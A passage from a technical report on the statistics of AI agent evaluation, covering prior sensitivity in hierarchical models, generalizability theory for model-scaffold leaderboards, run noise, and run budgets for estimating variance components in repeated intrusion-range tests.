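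One of the package's rules for comparing models also needs care with small samples. If the 95% posterior interval for one model lies entirely inside the interval for another, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose one model finishes 3 of 10 runs and another 45 of 100. With flat priors, the intervals are roughly 10–60% and 35–55%, so the models count as equivalent, yet the first model's success rate could easily be half the second's. A model with fewer runs tends to have a wider interval, which is more likely to contain another model's interval and lead to a finding of equivalence.

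The priors on the standard deviations have an even larger influence. For several levels, HiBayES uses a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a scale of 0.1. This prior puts 95% of its probability on standard deviations below 0.2. For a range with an average success rate of 50%, a standard deviation of 0.2 means that typical instances have rates between 45% and 55%. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but using this one for an instance effect would come close to assuming that all networks are equally hard.

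Their first example shows how strong the prior can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. In log-odds, these two scores have a standard deviation of 1.26, and the hierarchical model has only them to estimate the standard deviation between domains. If the scores are treated as exact, the prior pulls that estimate down to about 0.35, give or take 0.1. This barely changes the estimated scores for the two domains, because thousands of items outweigh the prior, but it would make a prediction for a third domain far too confident.

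### Varying the prior with three instances

An evaluator can detect this by fitting the model again with different priors. Suppose they have three instances and have run each so often that they know its success rate exactly. The rates are 27%, 50% and 73%, or −1, 0 and 1 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior on the mean and a half-normal prior of scale *h* on the instance standard deviation σ, the posterior for σ is proportional to

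$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The first two factors come from the three instances and the last from the prior. The table gives the result for four choices of *h*.

| Prior scale *h* | Posterior median of σ | 95% interval | Instance share on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.29–0.48 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.46–1.34 | 15% |
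| 1 | 1.03 | 0.52–2.16 | 24% |
| 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.58–4.09 | 37% |

The same three success rates give an instance share ranging from 4% to 37%, and the first and last intervals don't overlap. The first row has the narrowest interval, but nearly all of that precision comes from the prior. More runs wouldn't change these estimates, since the success rates are already exact.

More instances would reduce the prior's influence. With 30 instances and the same standard deviation of 1, the three wider priors would all give an estimate between about 0.95 and 1.05. The narrowest would still give about 0.65, so even 30 instances can't fully correct a badly wrong prior.

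The usual software checks don't reveal the problem. HiBayES reports whether its sampling chains agree and have run for long enough, and a posterior that only repeats the prior passes both checks. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting, which would show an evaluator that a scale of 0.1 allows almost no difference between instances. An evaluator can just as easily plot the prior and posterior of each standard deviation together. If the two curves nearly coincide, the runs have added very little information about that standard deviation.

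When the estimate depends this much on the prior, the evaluator can publish the whole table or choose a prior based on earlier tests on similar instances. The second option resembles Qiu's use of an ICC from earlier systems, but has the advantage that the width of the prior can reflect how uncertain the variance still is after those tests.

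## Agent leaderboards in which models meet several scaffolds

An evaluator who needs more network instances can usually build them, but only a few scaffolds exist for most kinds of task. Public leaderboards show how much evaluators can learn from two or three scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a research group at Princeton University maintains. The runs cover nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but each benchmark was run with only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one or two designed for that benchmark. The paper counts each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 appears more than once.

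As a check, Hardy and colleagues also analysed the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks. Its results cover nine models and four scaffolds, but only 18 of the 36 possible pairings.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, treats every score as a sample. An evaluator tests a model on certain tasks in certain scaffolds but wants to know how it would do on others like them. The *object of measurement* is what the evaluator wants to compare, such as models. A *facet* is a kind of test condition that could vary, such as the task or the scaffold. A model's *universe score* is its average score over all the tasks and scaffolds the evaluator would have accepted.

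The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from differences in universe scores. It also equals the squared correlation between the two. If both are normally distributed, a coefficient of 0.80 means that observed scores rank two randomly chosen models correctly about 85% of the time.

A generalizability study estimates the variance components from existing runs, much as the nested analysis of variance did for the 24 range runs. A *decision study* then uses those components to predict the coefficient for untried designs.

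Not all variation counts as error in a ranking. If every model meets the same tasks, a hard task lowers all their scores and leaves the order unchanged. The same is true of a scaffold that helps every model equally. The order changes only when a task or scaffold suits some models better than others. For *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the coefficient for ranking models is therefore

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{s} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{ts}}$$

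Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MT measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, and σ²_MS measures how much it depends on the scaffold. The residual σ²ₑ is the variance from everything else that affects a single run. Hardy and colleagues estimate these on the log-odds scale, where the residual is 3.29 by convention.

### A ceiling that more tasks can't raise

Adding tasks shrinks the model-task term and the residual, but not the model-scaffold term. Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-scaffold variance is 0.5, and there are two scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the coefficient is

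$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5/2} = 0.80$$

No number of tasks can raise it further. Reaching 0.90 would require at least five scaffolds. The table adds an invented model-task variance of 1 to show what different designs achieve.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.86 |

Doubling the scaffolds from two to four and halving the number of tasks keeps the total at 100 runs per model, and it ranks the models better than two scaffolds would even with 1,000 runs per model.

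The ceiling disappears if the evaluator wants to rank pairings of model and scaffold, because scaffold differences are then part of what the evaluator is measuring. The remaining error comes from tasks and single runs, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks.

### Results for the nine benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Models | Model-scaffold pairs | Coefficient for systems | Coefficient for models | Coefficient for models, unlimited tasks |
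|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
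| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The benchmarks rank systems very reliably, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficients for the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841. A benchmark with a model coefficient of 0.148 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order only about 63% of the time. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the model coefficient by at most about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline, and by almost nothing on Online-Mind2Web or USACO, which already have about 300 tasks each.

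Hardy and colleagues also estimate *inter-scaffold reliability*, the correlation between models' scores on the same tasks in two randomly chosen scaffolds. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents browse live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of published papers. On Online-Mind2Web, a model ranking from one scaffold would therefore be a poor predictor of the ranking from another.

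The published model coefficients seem to assume that each model runs in one scaffold. With *s* = 1, the ranking formula is almost the same as the formula for inter-scaffold reliability, and the published values are close (0.148 and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, 0.841 and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard). If this reading is right, averaging over all the scaffolds in a benchmark would raise the ceiling from 0.15 to 0.27 on Online-Mind2Web, which has two scaffolds, and from 0.89 to 0.96 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has three. The low coefficients still apply to the common practice of testing a model in a single scaffold.

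### What two scaffolds can identify

The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. Online-Mind2Web has nearly seven times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard, but its interval is still so wide that its two scaffolds could produce almost unrelated rankings or fairly similar ones.

The interaction estimate is imprecise because few models ran in both scaffolds. Online-Mind2Web has 13 models and 23 model-scaffold pairs, so ten models ran in both. Each gives one difference between scaffolds, and the interaction is estimated from the spread of these differences. With ten normally distributed values, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about half to 3.3 times the estimate. More tasks would make each difference more precise but wouldn't increase the number of differences.

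By the same count, only two of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini ran in both scaffolds, and only one of the 13 on USACO did. If no model had run in both, the data would determine only the sum of model variance and model-scaffold variance. Hardy and colleagues give both components the same prior, so the posterior median of the model's share of that sum would be exactly 0.5, whatever the results. The published single-scaffold ceilings, which estimate this share, are 0.55 for SWE-bench Verified Mini and 0.38 for USACO. Neither figure is strong evidence about how much scaffolds matter there. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that USACO has very little scaffold diversity.

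The scaffold's own variance, meaning how much scaffolds raise or lower every model's score, is even harder to estimate. Adding models doesn't help much, because two scaffolds provide only one comparison. On GAIA, the estimated share of variance due to the scaffold depends mainly on the statistical method. In a linear model, it is 4% by restricted maximum likelihood and 47% by Bayesian estimation. In a logistic model, the likelihood estimate is 3% and the Bayesian estimate is 19%.

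Differences in overall scaffold quality don't affect a ranking when every model is run with the same scaffolds, but they do affect claims about a score's absolute level. Hardy and colleagues define a second coefficient for such claims, which also treats variation in task difficulty, in scaffold quality and in how well scaffolds suit tasks as error. If the scaffold variance in the invented example were 1, the ceiling with two scaffolds would fall from 0.80 to 0.57. In the HAL data, absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. Intrusion tests are usually used to make absolute claims, such as that a model can take over a certain kind of network, so scaffold variance matters more for them than for a leaderboard.

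### Connected, identifiable and estimable

A pooled model of all nine benchmarks can use comparisons that no single benchmark provides. For such a sparse design, Hardy and colleagues distinguish three properties. A design is *connected* if a chain of shared models, scaffolds or benchmarks links all its results. Two variance components are *structurally identifiable* if pairs of runs that share one grouping do not always share the other. Components are *practically estimable* if the data determine them precisely enough to be useful.

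Shared models and scaffolds connect the benchmarks in the HAL data. Nine models appear on every benchmark, so the analysis can separate a model's general advantage from its advantage on one benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold, HAL Generalist, appears on eight benchmarks. A browser scaffold used on both AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web links the ninth benchmark to the rest. The other 11 scaffolds appear on one benchmark each, so the analysis cannot separate their general quality from their fit with that benchmark.

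The pooled estimates show how little identifiability guarantees.

| Source of variation | Groups in the data | Estimated standard deviation, log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Scaffold | 13 | 0.79 | 0.06–1.74 |
| Model × scaffold | 209 | 0.36 | 0.05–0.61 |
| Task × model | 18,856 | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Task × scaffold | 2,394 | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |

The estimated variances for models and scaffolds are almost the same, but the model variance is known to within a factor of about four, while the interval for the scaffold variance spans a factor of more than 800.

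The data contain over a thousand tasks, so they give a much better estimate of how much a scaffold's effect varies from task to task. A shift of one standard deviation, 1.03 in log-odds, would change a 50% success rate to 74%. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without improving its average. These shifts largely cancel on a leaderboard with many tasks, but an evaluator who tests one scaffold on one range observes only one shift and cannot average it out.

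### What the leaderboard runs leave mixed together

HAL rarely repeats a run with the same task, model and scaffold, so the analysis can't distinguish an effect specific to that combination from chance variation between runs. When Hardy and colleagues added a separate effect for every run, their reliability estimates hardly changed.

The mixture does little harm to model rankings, because both parts are error and both shrink as the evaluator adds tasks or scaffolds. But repeating the same runs would shrink only the part due to chance, so the HAL data can't show how much repeats would reduce the error. An evaluator with one range and a fixed set of scaffolds needs to know this.

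The statistical model also has no level for environment instances, so differences between copies of a task's environment enter the residual. This matters in practice for Online-Mind2Web because its tasks use live websites, which change. If an AI model ran in one scaffold before a group of sites changed and in the other afterwards, the change could look like a model-scaffold interaction.

An intrusion test could add instances as a further facet. If every model were tested on the same instances, the instances would add error to the ranking only because some suit particular models better than others. This error variance would equal the model-by-instance variance divided by the number of instances.

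### Spreading runs over benchmarks and scaffolds

Model rankings also depend on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than one, raises the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. We can also use their pooled estimates to compare designs with a second scaffold. Each design below uses 270 runs per model.

| Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Scaffolds | Coefficient |
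|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 135 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 30 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 15 | 2 | 0.82 |

These figures are calculated as if the estimated variance components were exact, but the model-scaffold variance could be close to zero or almost three times the estimate. They also exclude the cost of setting up a benchmark or scaffold.

The full HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 for about $8,100. Separately, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. Some agreement is inevitable because the full set includes those tasks. Some benchmarks contribute much more than others to the estimated reliability, and removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced it most.

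The Harbor Index supports the same general pattern but has too few tasks for a detailed analysis. Hardy and colleagues used only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks, and reliability fell when they raised the minimum to four or five. They suspect the drop is partly because the Harbor Index's creators didn't choose the tasks at random.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a smaller decision study, with five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks fully crossed. Its coefficient is 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so five models are too few to estimate the ranking's reliability precisely. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, at about 59% of the random variance. Moving to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Most of this gain probably comes from the benchmarks, since tripling them alone would give about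 0.50 if nearly all the error came from that interaction. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the number of scaffolds is always the main limit on reliability.

### Fuller crossings and repeated runs

Several 2026 benchmarks run the same models in more scaffolds (also called harnesses). *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. This gives 9 × 6 = 54 degrees of freedom for the model-scaffold interaction, compared with 9 for the ten models that ran in both scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web. It is unclear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. The correlation between a model's mean score and the spread of its scores across scaffolds was −0.73 for one measure of success but +0.16 for the share of tasks solved completely.

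*ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five scaffolds and compared each pass rate with that model's average across the five. The standard deviation of these differences was 1.4 percentage points in the scaffold OpenClaw and 4.7 in Claude Code, where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average. If run noise is about the same in every scaffold, the OpenClaw figure implies that it can't be much more than 1.6 points, so most of the variation in Claude Code probably reflects real interaction between model and scaffold.

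Model-scaffold interactions may partly come from training. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites work in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less.

In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), nine models' average scores spanned 27.2 points, while scaffolds' average effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points. Three identical runs of GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex give a direct measure of noise. Their mean scores were within 0.4 points of each other, although scores on individual tasks changed by 5.9 points on average between two runs. The researchers concluded that most scaffold effects were comparable to run-to-run variation. But Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 5.3 points between scaffolds, which noise of about 0.4 points can't explain unless Haiku is much less consistent than GPT-5.6 Terra.

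*MedicalHarness* (2026) goes further by running every model in every scaffold with several random seeds. This balanced design can separate the variance due to model, scaffold, their interaction, and repeated runs. Studies often compare the average variance across scaffolds for a fixed model with the average variance across models for a fixed scaffold. In this design, both averages contain the same interaction term, so which is larger depends only on the main effects and does not indicate whether scaffolds change the ranking of models.

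The same caution applies to comparisons of ranges. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the source of the Harbor data, found that the range across models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across scaffolds. Its statistical model had no interaction term, so any interaction was included in the residual. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, 12 models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points, and one model in five scaffolds spanned 4.9. The ratio is 3.4, but a range tends to grow with the number of things compared, and the ratio of standard deviations is only about 2.5. Some of the 4.9 points may also be run-to-run noise.

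### How much of a four-task swing could be run noise

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each pairing attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table gives the number each solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Total out of 45 |
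|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 | 28 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |

GPT-4o's success rate fell from 0.667 in the tool-calling scaffold to 0.400 in ReAct, a difference of four tasks. The order of the models also changed. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in Act but came last in ReAct.

The researchers reran one pairing, Sonnet with tool-calling, under identical settings. It solved 13 tasks instead of 11, with two tasks changing from failure to success. Under the simple assumption that four of the 15 tasks are coin flips for the model and the other 11 always come out the same, two tasks would change between runs on average, and the number solved would have a standard deviation of 1.0. Noise alone would then typically put the best and worst of four scaffolds about two tasks apart, and at least one of three models would show a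 gap of four or more about 12% of the time.

That estimate comes from a single rerun. If seven tasks each had a 50% chance of passing on any run, the rerun would have produced two or fewer changes 23% of the time. In that case, about half of the total pass/fail variance would lie within tasks, as it did for the coding agents. Noise alone would also produce a swing of at least four tasks in one of the three models more than half the time. The largest swing is therefore weak evidence of a scaffold effect on GPT-4o. A sign test on GPT-4o's results, with six tasks solved only in tool-calling and two only in ReAct, also provides only weak evidence (p = 0.29).

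The evidence that ReAct is worse in general is much stronger. It had the lowest score for all three models, and its total of 21 is ten below the best. Under either assumption about noise, noise alone would produce a gap that large between the best and worst of four totals about 1% of the time or less.

The matrix provides no evidence of a model-scaffold interaction. A two-way analysis of variance on the counts gives an interaction mean square of 0.47, but run noise alone should produce about 1.0 if four tasks each have a 50% chance of being solved. The estimated interaction component is therefore negative, and noise can account for all the changes in the models' order.

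Zhang and colleagues also found that the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance in single results and the model 0.8%. They interpret these figures only as an ordering, but the ordering reverses when ReAct is excluded. The sum of squares on the counts is then 4.2 for models and 1.6 for scaffolds.

HAL's researchers found that τ-bench's official few-shot scaffold loads examples that overlap with the test tasks, and excluded it from their analysis. The file they identified is for the airline tasks, so the retail matrix may be unaffected. But Hardy and colleagues list a few-shot scaffold among the three for τ-bench Airline, where leaked answers could have distorted the estimated interaction.

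Repeating all 12 pairings once would take another 180 runs. The estimate of run noise would then use 180 pairs of results instead of 15 and cover all three models and all four scaffolds.

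## How many levels 10, 30, 100 or 300 runs can identify

Suppose an evaluator plans to test one model on a 32-step range and can do 10, 30, 100 or 300 runs. A program can build as many instances of the range as the design needs. The evaluator has to decide which variance components to try to estimate and how to divide the runs among instances and scaffold seeds.

A variance component can be *identified*, *detectable* or *precise*. Identifying the instance component takes only two instances and a repeated run on one of them. A component is detectable if a test would usually distinguish it from zero, and precise if its interval is narrow enough to use in planning the next experiment. The constructed 24-run experiment identified all three components, but only the run variance was clearly above zero, and its interval was still wide, from 4.6 to 24.5.

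### The number of instances sets the limit

Suppose the evaluator runs the model so often on each instance that every instance mean is exact. Run noise has then disappeared, but the instances are still a sample, and another sample would have a different spread. If instance effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval comes from the chi-square distribution, as it did for the run variance in the 24-run experiment and as teaching notes from the University of Sheffield explain. For *g* exact means with a sample variance of *s*², and so *g* − 1 degrees of freedom, it is

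$$\frac{(g-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{(g-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}$$

where the denominators are the points below which 97.5% and 2.5% of the distribution lie.

| Instances | Interval for the variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27–39.5 | 0.52–6.3 |
| 5 | 0.36–8.3 | 0.60–2.9 |
| 10 | 0.47–3.3 | 0.69–1.8 |
| 20 | 0.58–2.1 | 0.76–1.5 |
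| 50 | 0.70–1.6 | 0.84–1.2 |
| 150 | 0.81–1.3 | 0.90–1.1 |

With three instances and an estimated standard deviation of 2 steps, the true standard deviation could be from 1 to nearly 13 steps. More runs on those three instances can't narrow this range. The same table applies to any other random level, so the top row applies to a benchmark with three scaffolds, however many tasks it has. With two scaffolds, the interval for the variance runs from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate.

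Researchers in other fields use rules of thumb for the smallest acceptable number of groups. *Fixed or random?* lists minimums of five, sometimes eight, in ecology, 10–20 in psychology and 30–50 in sociology, and calls the threshold apparently arbitrary. In the table, the upper end of the interval is 23 times as high as the lower end with five groups, and about twice as high with 50. The fields may disagree because the acceptable width depends on what the researcher wants to do with the variance. Below five groups, according to *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, the variance estimate may also be zero.

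### The chance of detecting an instance effect

Real instance means contain run noise. In the simplest design with repeats, the evaluator makes *n* runs on each of *g* instances and gives every run a new scaffold seed, so the run component includes the seeds. The test divides the mean square for instances by the mean square for runs. If instances differ, this ratio is larger than an ordinary F ratio by a factor of 1 + *n*σ²ₐ/σ²ₑ. The chance of a significant result, called the *power* of the test, is therefore

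$$P\left(F_{g-1,\;g(n-1)} > \frac{F_{\text{crit}}}{1 + n\,\sigma_a^2/\sigma_e^2}\right)$$

*The equivalence between likelihood ratio test and F-test for testing variance component* (Lu and Zhang, 2009) and *Further topics in random and mixed effects models* (University of Idaho) both give this formula, which is exact for normally distributed effects.

With six instances, five runs each and an ICC of 0.3, the ratio of instance variance to run variance is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, which multiplies the ordinary F ratio by 1 + 5 × 0.43 = 3.14. The critical value on 5 and 24 degrees of freedom is 2.62, so the ordinary F ratio has to exceed only 2.62/3.14 = 0.83. It does so in 54% of experiments, which gives the evaluator little better than an even chance of detecting the effect.

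The table gives the power for each budget with two and with five runs per instance. The last column shows the standard error of the estimated instance variance as a percentage of its true value.

| Runs | Instances × runs | Power at ICC 0.1 | Power at ICC 0.3 | Standard error at ICC 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 2 | 7% | 14% | 170% |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 10% | 23% | 209% |
| 30 | 15 × 2 | 10% | 31% | 92% |
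| 30 | 6 × 5 | 18% | 54% | 94% |
| 100 | 50 × 2 | 17% | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 20 × 5 | 36% | 93% | 48% |
| 300 | 150 × 2 | 34% | 98% | 28% |
| 300 | 60 × 5 | 71% | over 99% | 27% |

Ten runs are nearly useless for detecting differences between instances. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when instances are identical, and with ten runs split into five pairs, it detects a real difference only 7% of the time at an ICC of 0.1. Thirty runs can detect a large instance effect about half the time. Estimating an ICC of 0.3 with a standard error of no more than half its value, a lenient standard, takes about 100 runs. At an ICC of 0.1, even 300 runs in groups of five give a standard error of 54% of its value.

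For the same total number of runs, five per instance detect the instance effect more often than two, because repeats make the instance means less noisy. At an ICC of 0.3, the two designs estimate the instance variance with almost the same precision. With all 300 runs on three instances, 100 on each, the test detects the effect 93% of the time at that ICC, but the estimate of its size is poor, with a standard error of 102% of the variance. Fifteen instances with two runs each give a slightly better estimate with a tenth of the runs. The University of Southampton notes that in designs with random factors, extra replication helps most at the appropriate level.

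Lu and Zhang simulated 100,000 data sets for each design and found that a test with only two groups often misses real variance between groups. When the variance between groups equalled the variance within them, the test reached significance 66% of the time with two groups of 20 observations and 95% of the time with ten groups of 5. With two groups of 5, it missed the effect in about a quarter of experiments even when the variance between groups was nine times the variance within them.

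Switching from the F-test to another test won't recover the missing power. Lu and Zhang prove that in this balanced design, the likelihood ratio test always agrees with the F-test if it uses its exact distribution. The F-test is the most powerful unbiased test here, where "unbiased" means at least as likely to reject a false hypothesis as a true one.

### Adding scaffold seeds as a third level

Separating the variance due to scaffold seeds from the variance between runs requires at least two runs with some seeds, which leaves fewer instances for the same number of runs. The next table uses the constructed experiment's layout of two seeds per instance and two runs per seed, and treats that experiment's estimates of 4, 2 and 9 as the true variance components. Each instance takes four runs, so the designs for 10 and 30 runs use only 8 and 28.

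| Budget | Instances × seeds × runs | Standard errors: instances (4), seeds (2), runs (9) | Power for instances | Power for seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 10.8, 7.2, 6.4 | 10% | 9% |
| 30 | 7 × 2 × 2 | 4.5, 3.9, 3.4 | 24% | 14% |
| 100 | 25 × 2 × 2 | 2.3, 2.0, 1.8 | 62% | 29% |
| 300 | 75 × 2 × 2 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.0 | 96% | 59% |

All four designs identify all three levels (run, instance and seed), but with 10 or 30 runs, only the run variance is larger than about one standard error. A hundred runs will probably detect the instance component but not the seed component. Even 300 runs detect the seed component only 59% of the time, because it is small compared with the run variance.

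With 30 runs or fewer, the evaluator should therefore give every run a new seed and estimate two levels. Measuring the effect of seeds separately makes sense with several hundred runs, or when seeds appear to matter much more in a pilot than they do here.

The same budgets are far more useful for comparing means. *Cost and statistical efficiency of posture assessment by inclinometry and observation*, a study of paper mill workers, notes that variance components need substantially more data than means before their estimates stabilise. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference between two models that a test would detect 80% of the time. For *g* instances, with both models making *K* runs on each, it is

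$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{g}}$$

Here ω² is the variance across instances of the true difference between the models, and the other two terms are the models' run variances. Suppose both models have an instance variance of 4 and a run variance of 9, and their instance effects have a correlation of 0.5, so ω² is 4. With two runs per instance, the smallest detectable differences are 4.5, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.8 steps for 10, 30, 100 and 300 runs per model. The 4.5 is too low because it ignores the uncertainty of a variance estimated from five instances. Still, 30 runs per model can be enough to detect a lead of 3 steps, even though they estimate the instance variance very poorly.

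Repeats also help such comparisons when run noise is large. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The variances in the formula have to come from earlier data with repeated answers. Miller advises drawing whole clusters when estimating these variances from a subsample, so a pilot for a range test should include all the runs on each instance it uses.

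### Pass/fail scores need hundreds of pairs

Suppose the model finishes 40% of runs and the ICC is 0.2. The total variance of one result is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, of which 0.048 is between instances and 0.192 is within them. The chance that exactly one of two runs on the same instance finishes is twice the variance within instances, 2 × 0.192, or 38.4%. If all instances were equally hard, it would be 2 × 0.24, or 48%.

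An evaluator who counts disagreements therefore has to distinguish 38.4% from 48%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.52} + 0.84\sqrt{0.384 \times 0.616}\right)^2}{(0.48 - 0.384)^2} \approx 210$$

That is 420 runs, more than the largest budget. An experiment with 300 runs (150 pairs) would detect the effect about 66% of the time, and one with 100 runs (50 pairs) would detect it about 27% of the time. The calculation assumes the success rate is known. Estimating it from the same runs adds little uncertainty here, because the expected disagreement changes slowly when the success rate is near 50%.

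Running each instance more times considerably reduces the total number of runs needed, because each added run can be compared with all the earlier ones. Two runs give one pair to compare, three give three, and five give ten. If success rates follow a beta distribution, three runs per instance require roughly 76 instances (230 runs), and five require roughly 27 (135 runs). These figures rely on normal approximations, which are crude for so few instances, but the reduction is too large for that to matter. However, 27 instances can estimate a variance only to within a factor of about two.

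Scoring the number of steps can also reduce the number of pairs needed, because step scores usually have a higher ICC than pass/fail results. Reducing a score to pass or fail discards part of what the instance contributed. If progress is normally distributed and a run passes when its progress exceeds some threshold, a pass/fail ICC of 0.2 corresponds to an ICC of about 0.31 for the underlying progress. About 75 pairs would then be enough, whereas step scores with an ICC of 0.2 would still need about 190. Real step counts stop at 32, so the gain would be smaller on a range that the model often finishes.

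### Staggered designs

The balanced 24-run experiment has 5 degrees of freedom for instances, 6 for seeds and 12 for runs, so just over half are at the run level, where they are least needed. A *staggered nested* design repeats only some of the seeds. University of Idaho's *Treatment Designs with Nested or Nested and Crossed Factors* presents it as a way to balance the degrees of freedom across levels. With 24 runs, the evaluator could use eight instances and make three runs on each, two with one seed and one with another. This gives 7 degrees of freedom for instances, 8 for seeds and 8 for runs.

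The more even split doesn't guarantee better estimates. The table compares the two designs' standard errors, in squared steps, for two sets of true variance components.

| Design | Instances, seeds, runs: 4, 2, 9 | Instances, seeds, runs: 12, 6, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 6 × 2 × 2 | 5.0, 4.2, 3.7 | 10.0, 4.1, 0.8 |
| Staggered, 8 × (2 + 1) | 5.0, 5.5, 4.5 | 8.8, 3.8, 1.0 |

When run noise dominates, as in the middle column, the staggered design estimates the seed component less well. It has more seeds, but half of them have only one run, so their means are noisy. When the upper levels dominate, it estimates both of their components better. In both cases it gives a more precise overall mean, because it includes eight instances instead of six. An evaluator who doesn't know how large the components are might reasonably choose it for that reason, if two more instances are easy to add.

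Staggered data are unbalanced, and restricted maximum likelihood (REML) has an advantage with unbalanced data, as *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) also notes. *Estimation of variance components in staggered nested designs* (Khattree, Naik and Mason, 1997) proposes a simpler method for this layout that can't produce negative variance estimates, and compares it with analysis of variance by simulation.

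Lost runs can unbalance any design. Planning formulas usually assume balanced data, but *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* notes that unbalanced data are probably very common in epidemiology. A plan that requires exactly two runs on every instance should therefore include a few spare runs to replace any that are lost.

### Crossing scaffold versions with instances

An evaluator who compares two scaffold versions can save many runs by testing both on every instance. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* compares crossed trials, in which every psychiatrist gives some patients medication and others a placebo, with trials in which each psychiatrist gives only one of the two. In the balanced case, the crossed trial is always more efficient because differences between psychiatrists cancel.

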